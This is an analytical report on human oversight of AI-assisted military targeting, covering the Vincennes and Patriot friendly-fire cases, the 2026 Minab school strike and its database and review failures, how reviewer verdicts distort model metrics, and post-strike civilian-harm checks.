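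Crews faced this problem long before machine learning. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracks with other data and can guide missiles to a target. Kahn and colleagues claimed in a 2024 study for the think tank CSET that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The official inquiry supports only part of that claim.

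*Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) drew on the ship's data tapes, which show that Aegis correctly tracked the aircraft as it climbed to 13,500 feet. The tapes also show that the airliner's transponder sent only a Mode III code, which civilian aircraft use. But Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent Mode III codes too, so the code did not prove that this aircraft was civilian. People had to decide what type of aircraft it was. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft".

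The crew misidentified the airliner as an F-14 within moments of take-off. On a separate display, an operator saw a Mode II code, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The display kept picking up signals from the area where the operator had first pointed it, and did not follow the airliner unless someone moved it by hand. The operator announced an F-14 and the crew entered that label into the system, where an uncertain human judgement then looked like established data.

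As the aircraft approached, another sailor repeatedly reported that it was descending, although the read-out at the sailor's own console would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the same read-out in front of him but did not look at it. He later said of the sailors, "I had no reason to doubt them." The captain was also fighting Iranian gunboats and was watching a large screen that could not show altitude in real time. The ship first detected the aircraft seven minutes and five seconds before the captain decided to fire, and he had less than one minute to make that decision.

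Doctors who assisted the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening misread whatever contradicts it. Crowe and General George Crist, who led Central Command, disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crowe thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was approaching the ship and not answering warnings. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

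The crew's mistake also reached the public. Crowe first said that the aircraft was diving outside the normal air corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### The Patriot incidents, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Like Aegis, Patriot can engage targets with or without a person making the decision.

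According to Kahn and colleagues, the two services taught their crews to treat the machines very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to respond. Training emphasised "rote drills", and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, which required a person to confirm the engagement, but the crews still confirmed engagements of wrongly identified tracks.

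In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that the operating philosophy, displays and software did not suit the mission. Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties. A system that mistook one sortie in 5,000 for a missile would have produced about eight false targets, nearly as many as the real ones. Trusting the system made sense under heavy missile attack but was dangerous when so many friendly aircraft were flying.

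The Navy wanted people to make the decisions. Several sailors help identify each radar track on an Aegis ship, even when the system could do it. A 1991 training manual warned that the ship's identification equipment might be faulty. But it also said that if time was short and the contact had not replied correctly, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", so sailors who followed the manual would shoot despite doubting the equipment.

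Kahn and colleagues conclude that doctrine and training strongly affect how much crews rely on a machine, and that neither approach removes the risk. A handful of accidents, 15 years apart and involving different threats, cannot show which policy is safer. But the details suggest that "trust the human" and "trust the machine" are both poor rules. The Patriot crews accepted a label from a machine, and the officer on the *Vincennes* accepted one from a colleague. In both cases, someone needed to check the label against a second piece of evidence. On the *Vincennes*, that evidence was already displayed on a console a few inches away.

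Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that these are mostly design problems, and that once a system is in service, "the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed". The *Vincennes* case partly supports this. Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft is ascending or descending, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon promised to modify the displays. The Patriot case is evidence against it, because the Army could have chosen a slower mode and different training without changing the hardware.

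### Pressure to approve

An officer who reviews an AI recommendation also knows that superiors want speed. Stanley describes the Pentagon's aim as "making better decisions faster", and the Air Force presents its experiments as a way to "accelerate the kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Probasco reports that the general who championed Maven in the 18th Airborne Corps judged its developers by the efficiency of targeting. That was a sensible way to get working software quickly, but if commanders judge reviewers the same way, an officer who sends back one in five recommendations for another look will seem to be slowing the process down.

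An officer may also face more blame for wrongly refusing a strike than for wrongly approving one. If the officer refuses and the launcher then fires on American troops, everyone will know who refused. If the officer approves a strike on the wrong vehicle, the error may never be discovered, and several others will have endorsed the recommendation. No one was disciplined after the *Vincennes* incident. Crist had issued a letter of censure to the officer who passed on the false altitude, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. The stress the crew was under gave decent reasons for leniency, but an officer in a similar position might reasonably conclude that firing is safer for a career than waiting.

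Software can unintentionally add to the pressure to approve recommendations quickly. When a screen shows 40 recommendations waiting, a clock beside each one and a firing unit standing by, everyone in the room can see the delay. The screen does not show what an analyst might find with two more minutes, such as a bus stop next to the target.

The way an organisation measures work can affect whether operators are rewarded for rejecting AI recommendations. The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour counts a dismissed target as a decision, so a unit that rejects 300 bad recommendations gets credit for them. If a unit counts only strikes, those rejections look like wasted work.

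Witnesses told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions for defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. The most useful answers would be numbers that the Pentagon has not published for the Iran war: how many people approved the first 1,000 targets, how recently anyone had checked each one, and how many recommendations they turned down.

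## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Teachers were sending pupils home because the war had begun, and parents were on their way to collect them. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 deaths, all identified by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. Other counts differ, and Iranian officials at first gave higher figures.

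The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been part of that base. Within two weeks of the strike, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US military investigation had found that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data was the cause. The US government has not formally accepted these findings. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

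The Pentagon had still not published the investigation on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), or on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Anyone can check the building's history in commercial satellite images, but nearly everything known about decisions inside the US military comes from anonymous officials.

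### How a naval building became a school

In satellite images from 2013, the building is inside the IRGC compound. The New York Times found that by 2016 a fence separated it from the base, the nearby watchtowers were gone, and it had three public entrances. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the dividing wall to 2015 and the new entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

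The base next door stayed in use. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts it less than 100 yards away. Its continued use probably made the change easier to miss. An analyst who checked whether the IRGC still occupied the site would have concluded that it did, and been right about most of the block. To catch the error, an analyst would have had to check each building separately.

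### The record that nobody updated

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which collects and analyses intelligence for the US military, keeps the official database of possible targets, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). Each location in it has a basic encyclopedia (BE) number that identifies it, and one organisation is responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the organisation responsible for the Minab site's entry was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff.

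MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. During operations in Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data was 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. The DIA is replacing MIDB with a more automated system, MARS (Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System), but is years behind schedule.

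Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA, which paid more attention to China, North Korea and Iran's missiles. When President Trump made the navy a leading target of the war, planners turned to a part of the database that analysts had little reason to maintain before then. The DIA's data still labelled the school building as military when it reached Central Command.

This was mainly an organisational failure. A regular review of old entries could have caught the error, but a former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that nobody may look at an entry again until commanders consider a strike. This is an understandable way to save analysts' time, since the military will never attack most of the places in the database. But it means that thousands of old entries may need checking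 at once in the weeks before a war, when analysts are busiest. In the weeks before this war, planners also added hundreds more locations to the Iran list.

### The analyst's note

In 2019, one analyst noticed that the Minab site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to MIDB, so the note never reached the people who prepared the strike. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody corrected the database.

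The analyst's finding was correct, but the organisation had no reliable way to pass it on. An automatic connection between the two systems, or a message to whoever was responsible for the entry, could have corrected the record seven years before the strike. It isn't publicly known whether the analyst tried to send such a message. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, so other notes may also have failed to reach it. MARS would help only if it drew on the tools where analysts write their notes.

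Bloomberg published the story of the note in June. The Los Angeles Times ran it too, and The Decoder credits that newspaper, so the three articles amount to one piece of reporting. In CNN's July report, one source said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes at the site and that the finding never reached the database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). This could be independent confirmation, or the same official could have spoken to both Bloomberg and CNN.

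### The checks before the strike

Central Command still had several chances to catch the error. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, places the likely failure in target development, when staff must confirm that a proposed target is lawful. Under US doctrine, they should use current data from several kinds of intelligence and not simply accept the label in a database. When the DIA's data is old, officers should update it with newer images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

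The images they used were about seven years old, according to The New York Times as cited by The Decoder. If that is right, they dated from around 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the football pitch were already there, so the age of the images can't fully explain the mistake. Either nobody examined them closely, or someone looked at them and saw what the label had led them to expect.

A military lawyer also reviews proposed targets. Just Security notes that a legal review based on the DIA's label would not have exposed the error, because striking an IRGC naval building in a war with Iran is lawful. The lawyer could have caught it only by asking how old the label was.

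People also review the target list in the last day or two before a strike, as Albergotti (2026) describes in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. A reviewer who notices something odd commonly sends the target for change detection by computer-vision software. Nobody has established whether anyone requested this for Minab. The procedure is weak because the software, which is good at spotting changes, runs only after a person has noticed something odd. Running it on every fixed target would very likely have drawn attention to the new wall, along with a great many harmless changes at other sites.

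Target vetting is an optional procedure that checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets, but it is unclear whether it used target vetting.

### Warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed

CNN's most serious allegation is that senior commanders bypassed automatic warnings that the intelligence on targets was out of date and approved the strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. According to its sources, the warnings came from the platform staff use to develop targets. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that two of CNN's three sources gave "expediency" as the reason, in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

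If this account is accurate, the software worked at this step and the failure was the commanders'. They could have had the marked entries rechecked or left them off the first day's list. Ships and missile launchers may need to be struck quickly at the start of a war because they move once bombing begins, but that reason doesn't apply to a two-storey building.

CNN does not report how many warnings there were, and the number matters for judging the decision. Suppose 400 of the first 1,000 targets had one, and each recheck took an analyst half an hour. The rechecks would have taken 200 hours, or one ten-hour day for 20 analysts. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" choosing targets, so on these invented figures the rechecks would have been feasible. But if nearly every entry in an ageing database produced a warning, commanders may have stopped reading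 the warnings as information about particular targets, much as SOC analysts do with a rule that triggers alerts all day. That would be a poor excuse, but the problem would need a different fix.

### The missing civilian-harm staff

Until 2025 the Pentagon employed people to find schools near targets. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) reports that in August 2022, after a series of mistaken strikes, the Pentagon announced a plan to reduce civilian casualties, and that it hired about 166 people to carry it out. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), a ProPublica investigation, describes a plan that included real-time maps of where civilians were and deeper study of the risks before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, months before the war, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "lethality"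 the priority.

Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises Bloomberg's September investigation for the technology site Gizmodo. Civilian-harm staffing across the department had fallen by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, which fits Crootof's starting figure. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

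One person spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would need 167 hours, or about four working weeks. A team of ten could do it in two long days. In practice the team would start with targets near homes, schools and hospitals, and a building that stood on a town block and had its own website would have had a good chance of being among them. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists advice on civilian surroundings among the improvements US forces had made in recent years, along with using multiple intelligence sources and confirming that each target was lawful. The staff cuts are the only reported failure at Minab that the Pentagon's leaders chose.

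### Whom each account blames

| Account | Main claim | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, March | Analysts missed the change or failed to record it | The people who compile target lists |
| The New York Times, March | Nobody rechecked old DIA data | Human error, with new technology an unlikely cause |
| Bloomberg, June, via The Decoder | The 2019 note sat in an unconnected tool | The organisation and its databases |
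| CNN, July, via Cohen | Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Senior commanders |
| Bloomberg, September, via Torpey | Poor intelligence, outdated imagery and too much trust in Maven | Several links, including users of the software |
| Palantir, September | No evidence that its software was at fault | The government's data |

Most of these claims are compatible because they concern different steps in the process. It is possible both that no one acted on an analyst's note in 2019 and that a commander dismissed a warning in 2026. The sources also have different interests. Officials who supplied the intelligence have an interest in blaming the commanders who used it, commanders in blaming the data or the software, and Palantir in defending its software. All the reporting on the note, the warnings and the over-reliance rests on unnamed officials, whereas Palantir's denial came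 from a spokesperson.

The earliest reports differ on what the military thought it was hitting. One person told The Washington Post that the school building was on the list as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Later accounts describe an IRGC facility.

The reports also conflict on how much the AI did. Albergotti's sources thought the compound had probably come from a list that the US had built up over decades, so software wasn't needed to find it. The Washington Post reported that the Maven Smart System suggested targets for the campaign, issued their coordinates and ranked them. Bloomberg's September account reconciles the two. According to its sources, the site was entered into Maven with other candidates, already labelled as an IRGC facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. If so, the error predated Maven's recommendation, but Maven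 gave the site higher priority. The Decoder adds that Claude, the Anthropic model inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times describes a smaller role, in which Claude pointed officers to places of interest and did not directly create targets. Neither report links Claude to the school specifically.

The military could have settled more of this by now. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Cohen reports that analysts finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which the DIA reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace that stage. The investigating officer delivered a report to Central Command in April,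 and Central Command has held it since. Speaking for Central Command, the same official said the failures went back years and needed more study. Only a handful of officers could read what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, so commanders who were still bombing Iran had little chance to learn from those accounts.

### Whether this was automation bias

Cooper said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call at Minab. Both may well be right, but a human decision does not rule out automation bias.

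Bloomberg's sources describe something close to an error of omission. Some users at Central Command expected Maven to flag old records and contradictions in the intelligence, although it is unclear why. When it flagged nothing, they apparently took the entry to be sound. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". This is consistent with Bloomberg's account, since software can work as specified while its users rely on it for a check it was not built to perform.

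Just Security raises a related possibility, that Maven gave the old label "a false aura of analytical confidence". In MIDB, the entry was one among thousands, and an experienced officer would have known how old such entries can be. On a ranked list of recommended targets, with precise coordinates beside it, the same entry could look like a fresh finding. Users had a fair chance to question it if the screen showed the date of the last check next to the recommendation, but no public account describes the screen.

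CNN's account suggests a different error, in which commanders relied on software too little by dismissing correct automatic warnings. Their reported motive was speed, not distrust, so this isn't really algorithm aversion. Both accounts can be true if the warnings appeared in a different system from the one used by those who trusted Maven, or if the commanders saw the warnings and their staff did not. They cannot both describe the same person looking at the same screen, because that person would have had to ignore a warning while being reassured that there was none.

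The same mistake has happened without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA, using outdated maps, had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had "suffered in recent years as our work force has been spread thin". Most of this also happened in the Minab case, with the DIA in place of the CIA. So the Minab strike might have happened without Maven, and nobody can tell from a single case whether Maven made it more likely.

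Maven could plausibly have contributed to the strike by speeding up targeting. Work on target lists that once took hours took minutes, and Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the first day left less time for extra confirmation. Maven made it possible to hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, but the government chose that pace over a slower one with more checking.

The case also does not establish an error rate. The Minab strike is widely known because so many children died. If another outdated entry led to a missile hitting an empty warehouse, it probably went unreported. To measure over-reliance, investigators would need to know how many of the first day's targets had outdated records, how many of those the reviewers caught, and how often reviewers opened the underlying evidence when Maven showed no problem. The last figure might be in Maven's logs. A comparison with targets that staff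 prepared without Maven would be even more informative.

Albergotti argues the opposite, that AI "would not be likely to make" this error because software can take in far more satellite images and public records than people can. This is reasonable for a system built to compare images or search the internet for schools, but it doesn't apply to the software Central Command was using to rank its targets, which had the wrong label as an input. The military may have trusted AI too much to rank targets and used it too little to check them.

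### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to Bloomberg's September reporting, summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The software can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command also uses more public information in its targeting and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

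These changes are well suited to preventing this kind of error. The school was on Google Maps, and searching public sources for every target is a huge, tedious task that software does better than tired people. The published accounts of the changes don't mention any new civilian-harm staff.

Before the strike, users wrongly assumed that Maven checked for old records. Now that it does, they will be more inclined to rely on it and may again expect more than it delivers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 entries are wrong and reviewers working by hand catch 12, leaving eight. If the new software catches 15 and reviewers stop checking the entries it doesn't flag, five errors remain. If it catches only ten and reviewers stop checking the rest, ten remain, which is worse than before. If it catches 15 and reviewers still catch the same share of what remains, two are left. Central Command has not published how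 many errors the software finds or misses, so users can't know which of these cases they are in.

Maven also cannot correct MIDB, the official database. If it flags a building as a school, staff can remove that building from the day's list, but the old label stays in the database until someone at the responsible agency changes it by hand.

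## How operators' decisions return to the data, and what is never checked

The old label on the Minab school stayed in the database because nobody changed it. Operators also create new labels all day, often without thinking of it as data entry. When an imagery analyst confirms a box marked "launcher", or a SOC analyst closes an alert as benign, the software can store that verdict with the detection. Engineers may later use these verdicts to evaluate the model or train its next version. Microsoft's threat-intelligence team similarly reuses the corrections its experts make to draft reports.

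This loop is valuable when the verdicts are right, because each correction is an example of a mistake the model makes in actual use. Wrong verdicts enter the data in the same form as right ones.

### Why careless review makes a model look better

Suppose a model produces 1,000 detections, of which 900 are right. Reviewers confirm all 900. They also confirm 80 of the 100 wrong ones and reject the other 20. The record then contains 980 confirmed detections:

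recorded precision = 980 ÷ 1,000 = 98%

true precision = 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90%

A manager who reads the record sees 20 errors where there were 100. If *p* is the true precision, and reviewers reject a share *c* of the wrong detections and none of the right ones, then

recorded precision = 1 − (1 − *p*)*c*

If reviewers reject nothing, any model's recorded precision is 100%. Suppose a new version is worse, with a true precision of 85%, but reviewers have come to trust the system and reject only one in ten of its errors. Its recorded precision is 98.5%, so it looks like an improvement.

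If engineers retrain the model on the 980 confirmed detections, about 80 of its "launcher" examples (8%) will show something else. The damage may be small if these are a random mix of objects. But if 60 of them are water tankers, the next version will train on 60 pictures of tankers labeled as launchers. It will probably flag more tankers and give them higher scores, which makes reviewers less likely to object.

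A second person could reveal the gap by labelling a sample of confirmed detections without seeing the first person's label. In a sample of 200, about 16 would be wrong. This works only if the image shows enough to identify the object. If a tanker under a tarpaulin looks just like a launcher from above, both people may make the same mistake, and only later evidence from the site could correct it.

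### Items that nobody labels

Reviewers label only what the model flags. Suppose it also missed 50 launchers among 20,000 vehicles it did not flag. Nobody opened those images, so the team can't calculate what share of the launchers the model found. Retraining can make this worse because training software commonly treats any part of an image without a box as background, which turns each missed launcher into an example of something to ignore.

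To find the missed launchers, people have to inspect unflagged vehicles at random. They would inspect an average of 400 for each launcher they found, so this work is easy to postpone.

Operators' decisions leave similar gaps in the data. If a commander refuses to strike a suspected launcher, nobody may ever learn whether it was one unless it fires. A unit that studies only its strikes can find out when it attacked the wrong things, but it will learn little about the real targets it turned down.

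### Checking outcomes in a SOC and in intelligence

A stored verdict records what a reviewer thought, so establishing what was actually there requires an outcome check. For example, a SOC analyst can phone the employee whose account logged in from abroad, or examine the laptop for malware. SOCs have a strong reason to follow up confirmed intrusions, because they must find out how far the attacker got before they can remove the attacker.

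Closed alerts rarely get this treatment, and a missed attack may be discovered only when someone outside the organization reveals it. In the breaches that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2024, 57% of victims first learned of the intrusion from an outside source, sometimes from the attacker's ransom note. Mandiant's clients may not be typical. After such a discovery, someone still has to find and relabel the alerts that analysts had closed, or a model trained on the old verdicts will learn that the attack was harmless.

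To check an intelligence judgement, a reviewer needs a probability, a deadline and an event that clearly happens or doesn't. A reviewer can score "Country A will probably attack country B within 30 days" on day 31, but can't score "A may seek to increase pressure on B", because almost anything A does would fit it.

A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast that A will attack B scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if A attacks and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. One score reveals little about an analyst, but a large set of scored forecasts shows how well calibrated the analyst is. Warnings are harder to score, because if B mobilises in response to the forecast and A backs down, a sound judgement will count as a miss.

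Published accuracy scores for real intelligence assessments are rare, so outsiders cannot tell how often agencies score their own assessments internally. In a 2014 study, Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. The forecasts were generally accurate, and the analysts were more cautious than their record justified. The reports predate modern language models, so the scores are not evidence of whether AI-assisted assessments are better or worse.

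### What the US military checks after a strike

After a strike, analysts assess the damage, usually from images, to decide whether the weapon hit and whether the target still works. A direct hit on the wrong building passes the first test, and someone has to investigate who was inside to discover that the building was a school.

The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* describes how the US military assesses reports of civilian harm. These reports may come from troops, journalists, charities or local people. Staff first look for a US operation near the reported time and place, and can recommend dropping the case if they find none. Otherwise, people who were not directly involved in the strike review planning records, drone video, intelligence and outside accounts. They decide whether it is "more likely than not" that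 civilians were killed or injured. The command can reopen a case if new information appears.

The 2025 air campaign in Yemen gives some idea of how much this procedure finds. US forces carried out more than 1,000 strikes in seven weeks. By 1 February 2026, Central Command had accepted that three of its operations killed 153 civilians and injured 243, and it was still assessing 15 other incidents. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) counts at least 224 civilians killed in at least 30 incidents. Airwars had referred all three accepted cases to the military, so they are little evidence that the military finds such harm on its own.

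Nobody from the units involved visited the three sites or interviewed witnesses because, according to the department, the area was contested. Even so, the military accepted five deaths for one strike, more than the three or four Airwars had first estimated.

The department's report also contains an error. Its table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured in a strike near Saada, but the text reverses the two numbers. Only the table's figures match the total, so anyone who built a dataset from the text would undercount the deaths by 21. Neither the table nor the text records whether AI helped select the targets, so readers can't use the cases to compare strikes with and without it.

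The Rainforest Journalism Fund cites a 2020 study that found most civilian casualty incidents since the 9/11 attacks had gone uninvestigated. Even so, the United States is one of the few countries whose military publishes findings from such investigations. Airwars ranks the United Kingdom last among the countries it reviewed, with no system for tracking civilian casualties or investigating harm.

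The Pentagon has since reduced its capacity to investigate civilian harm. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which studies how to prevent and respond to such harm, shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of September, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). Two officials told Turse that the remaining staff cannot investigate major incidents such as Minab (*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, 2026).

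Work on a shared database of civilian-harm cases also stopped. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the database had been on track for first use on 1 October 2025, and warned that the department may now fail to comply with a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires. On the day these findings appeared, the top US commander for the Iran war said the military had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) notes that the military could have used the database to do so.

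### Lewis's case for checking afterwards

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek on 26 November 2026 that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can repeat those mistakes faster. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, also quotes Lewis as saying that without such checks, militaries cannot know whether their tools make things better or worse.

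The argument is persuasive for a long campaign. US and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran in the first month. If 1% of those strikes were mistakes with a common cause, such as outdated records, and were spread evenly over the month, there would have been 130 wrong strikes. Commanders could have avoided about 100 of them if investigators had found the cause after a week and commanders had acted on it. But checking afterwards could not have helped anyone hit on the first day, so it does not replace checks before a strike. No one has tested the judgement that the lack of checking afterwards is the biggest risk.

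Lewis adds that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm. An exception is the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, which developed a map layer showing civilian surroundings for the Maven Smart System. The centre lost most of its staff in the same year.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Without official figures on AI's effects, outsiders have tried to estimate them. On 18 November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published Namir Shabibi's analysis of US strikes in Somalia, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Shabibi (2026) used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes to compare the two years before Maven's detection models arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

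| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for the other 19. The change from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 is based on only roughly nine strikes before and just over 30 after, so it could easily be chance.

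No one outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes used AI. Shabibi notes that the number of US strikes assisted by Maven's algorithms is classified. That number may have been low at first, since the analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the early models.

The rules for strikes also changed before Maven arrived. In 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and allowed lower-ranking commanders to approve strikes.

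The number of strikes was also rising. Africa Command, which runs US operations in Somalia, declared 33 strikes between 2012 and the end of the Obama administration, 19 of them in 2016, according to The War Horse. Strikes then surged from April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived. Shabibi's "before" period therefore combines about 16 months under the old rules with eight under the new, looser ones. Comparing only strikes under the looser rules would be fairer, although the group from before Maven would then contain just a few dozen.

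Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion, but they can't show that Maven increased harm either. Maven could have contributed to the increase in strikes, because it aimed to find targets faster, but the increase had started without it. To separate the causes, researchers would need to know for each strike whether AI contributed, which rules applied and who died.

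If engineers had used the military's own casualty counts to score targeting in 2020, almost every strike would have looked free of civilian harm. The Intercept (2020) reported that, by February of that year, Africa Command had accepted only two civilian casualties from hundreds of strikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade. Both died in one strike in April 2018. In 2025 the command re-examined the footage using new methods and added a third victim, a teenage boy.

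Less information about new strikes is now public. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

### Loss of skill

People who only review a model's findings get less practice at finding things. An imagery analyst who judges the model's boxes still practises telling a tanker from a launcher, but no longer searches unmarked images. An intelligence analyst who mostly edits drafts may similarly get less practice at building an argument from the reports. If reviewers' skills decline, they will catch fewer of the model's errors, so its recorded precision will rise.

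The clearest measurement comes from a 2025 medical study, in which Budzyń and colleagues followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in examinations they carried out without AI. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

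The evidence from aviation is more mixed. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying skills were mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

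None of these measurements comes from intelligence work, and the rate at which people lose skill at looking for growths or flying an aircraft may be a poor guide to how quickly an analyst loses the ability to weigh conflicting reports. An imagery agency could measure the loss directly by having analysts search some raw footage without the model every few months and comparing their results over time. Their searches would also produce labels for objects the model had missed.

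## Training, interface design, procedures and law as safeguards

Regular practice without the AI model would take each analyst at an imagery agency perhaps a few days a year. Most other safeguards add seconds or minutes to every decision, and few organisations have time for all of them. Whether a safeguard is worth the time depends on the errors it catches and on how people use it when they have a backlog.

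### What operators learn about the software

The U.S. Army is preparing an eight-hour, hands-on course for soldiers who will operate the Maven Smart System. Its staff college plans to add Maven to the core curriculum for mid-career officers. The official who leads the training plan said Maven was "being fielded so fast" that the Army had to deliver training as quickly as possible. A week of lessons for instructors ended on 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began.

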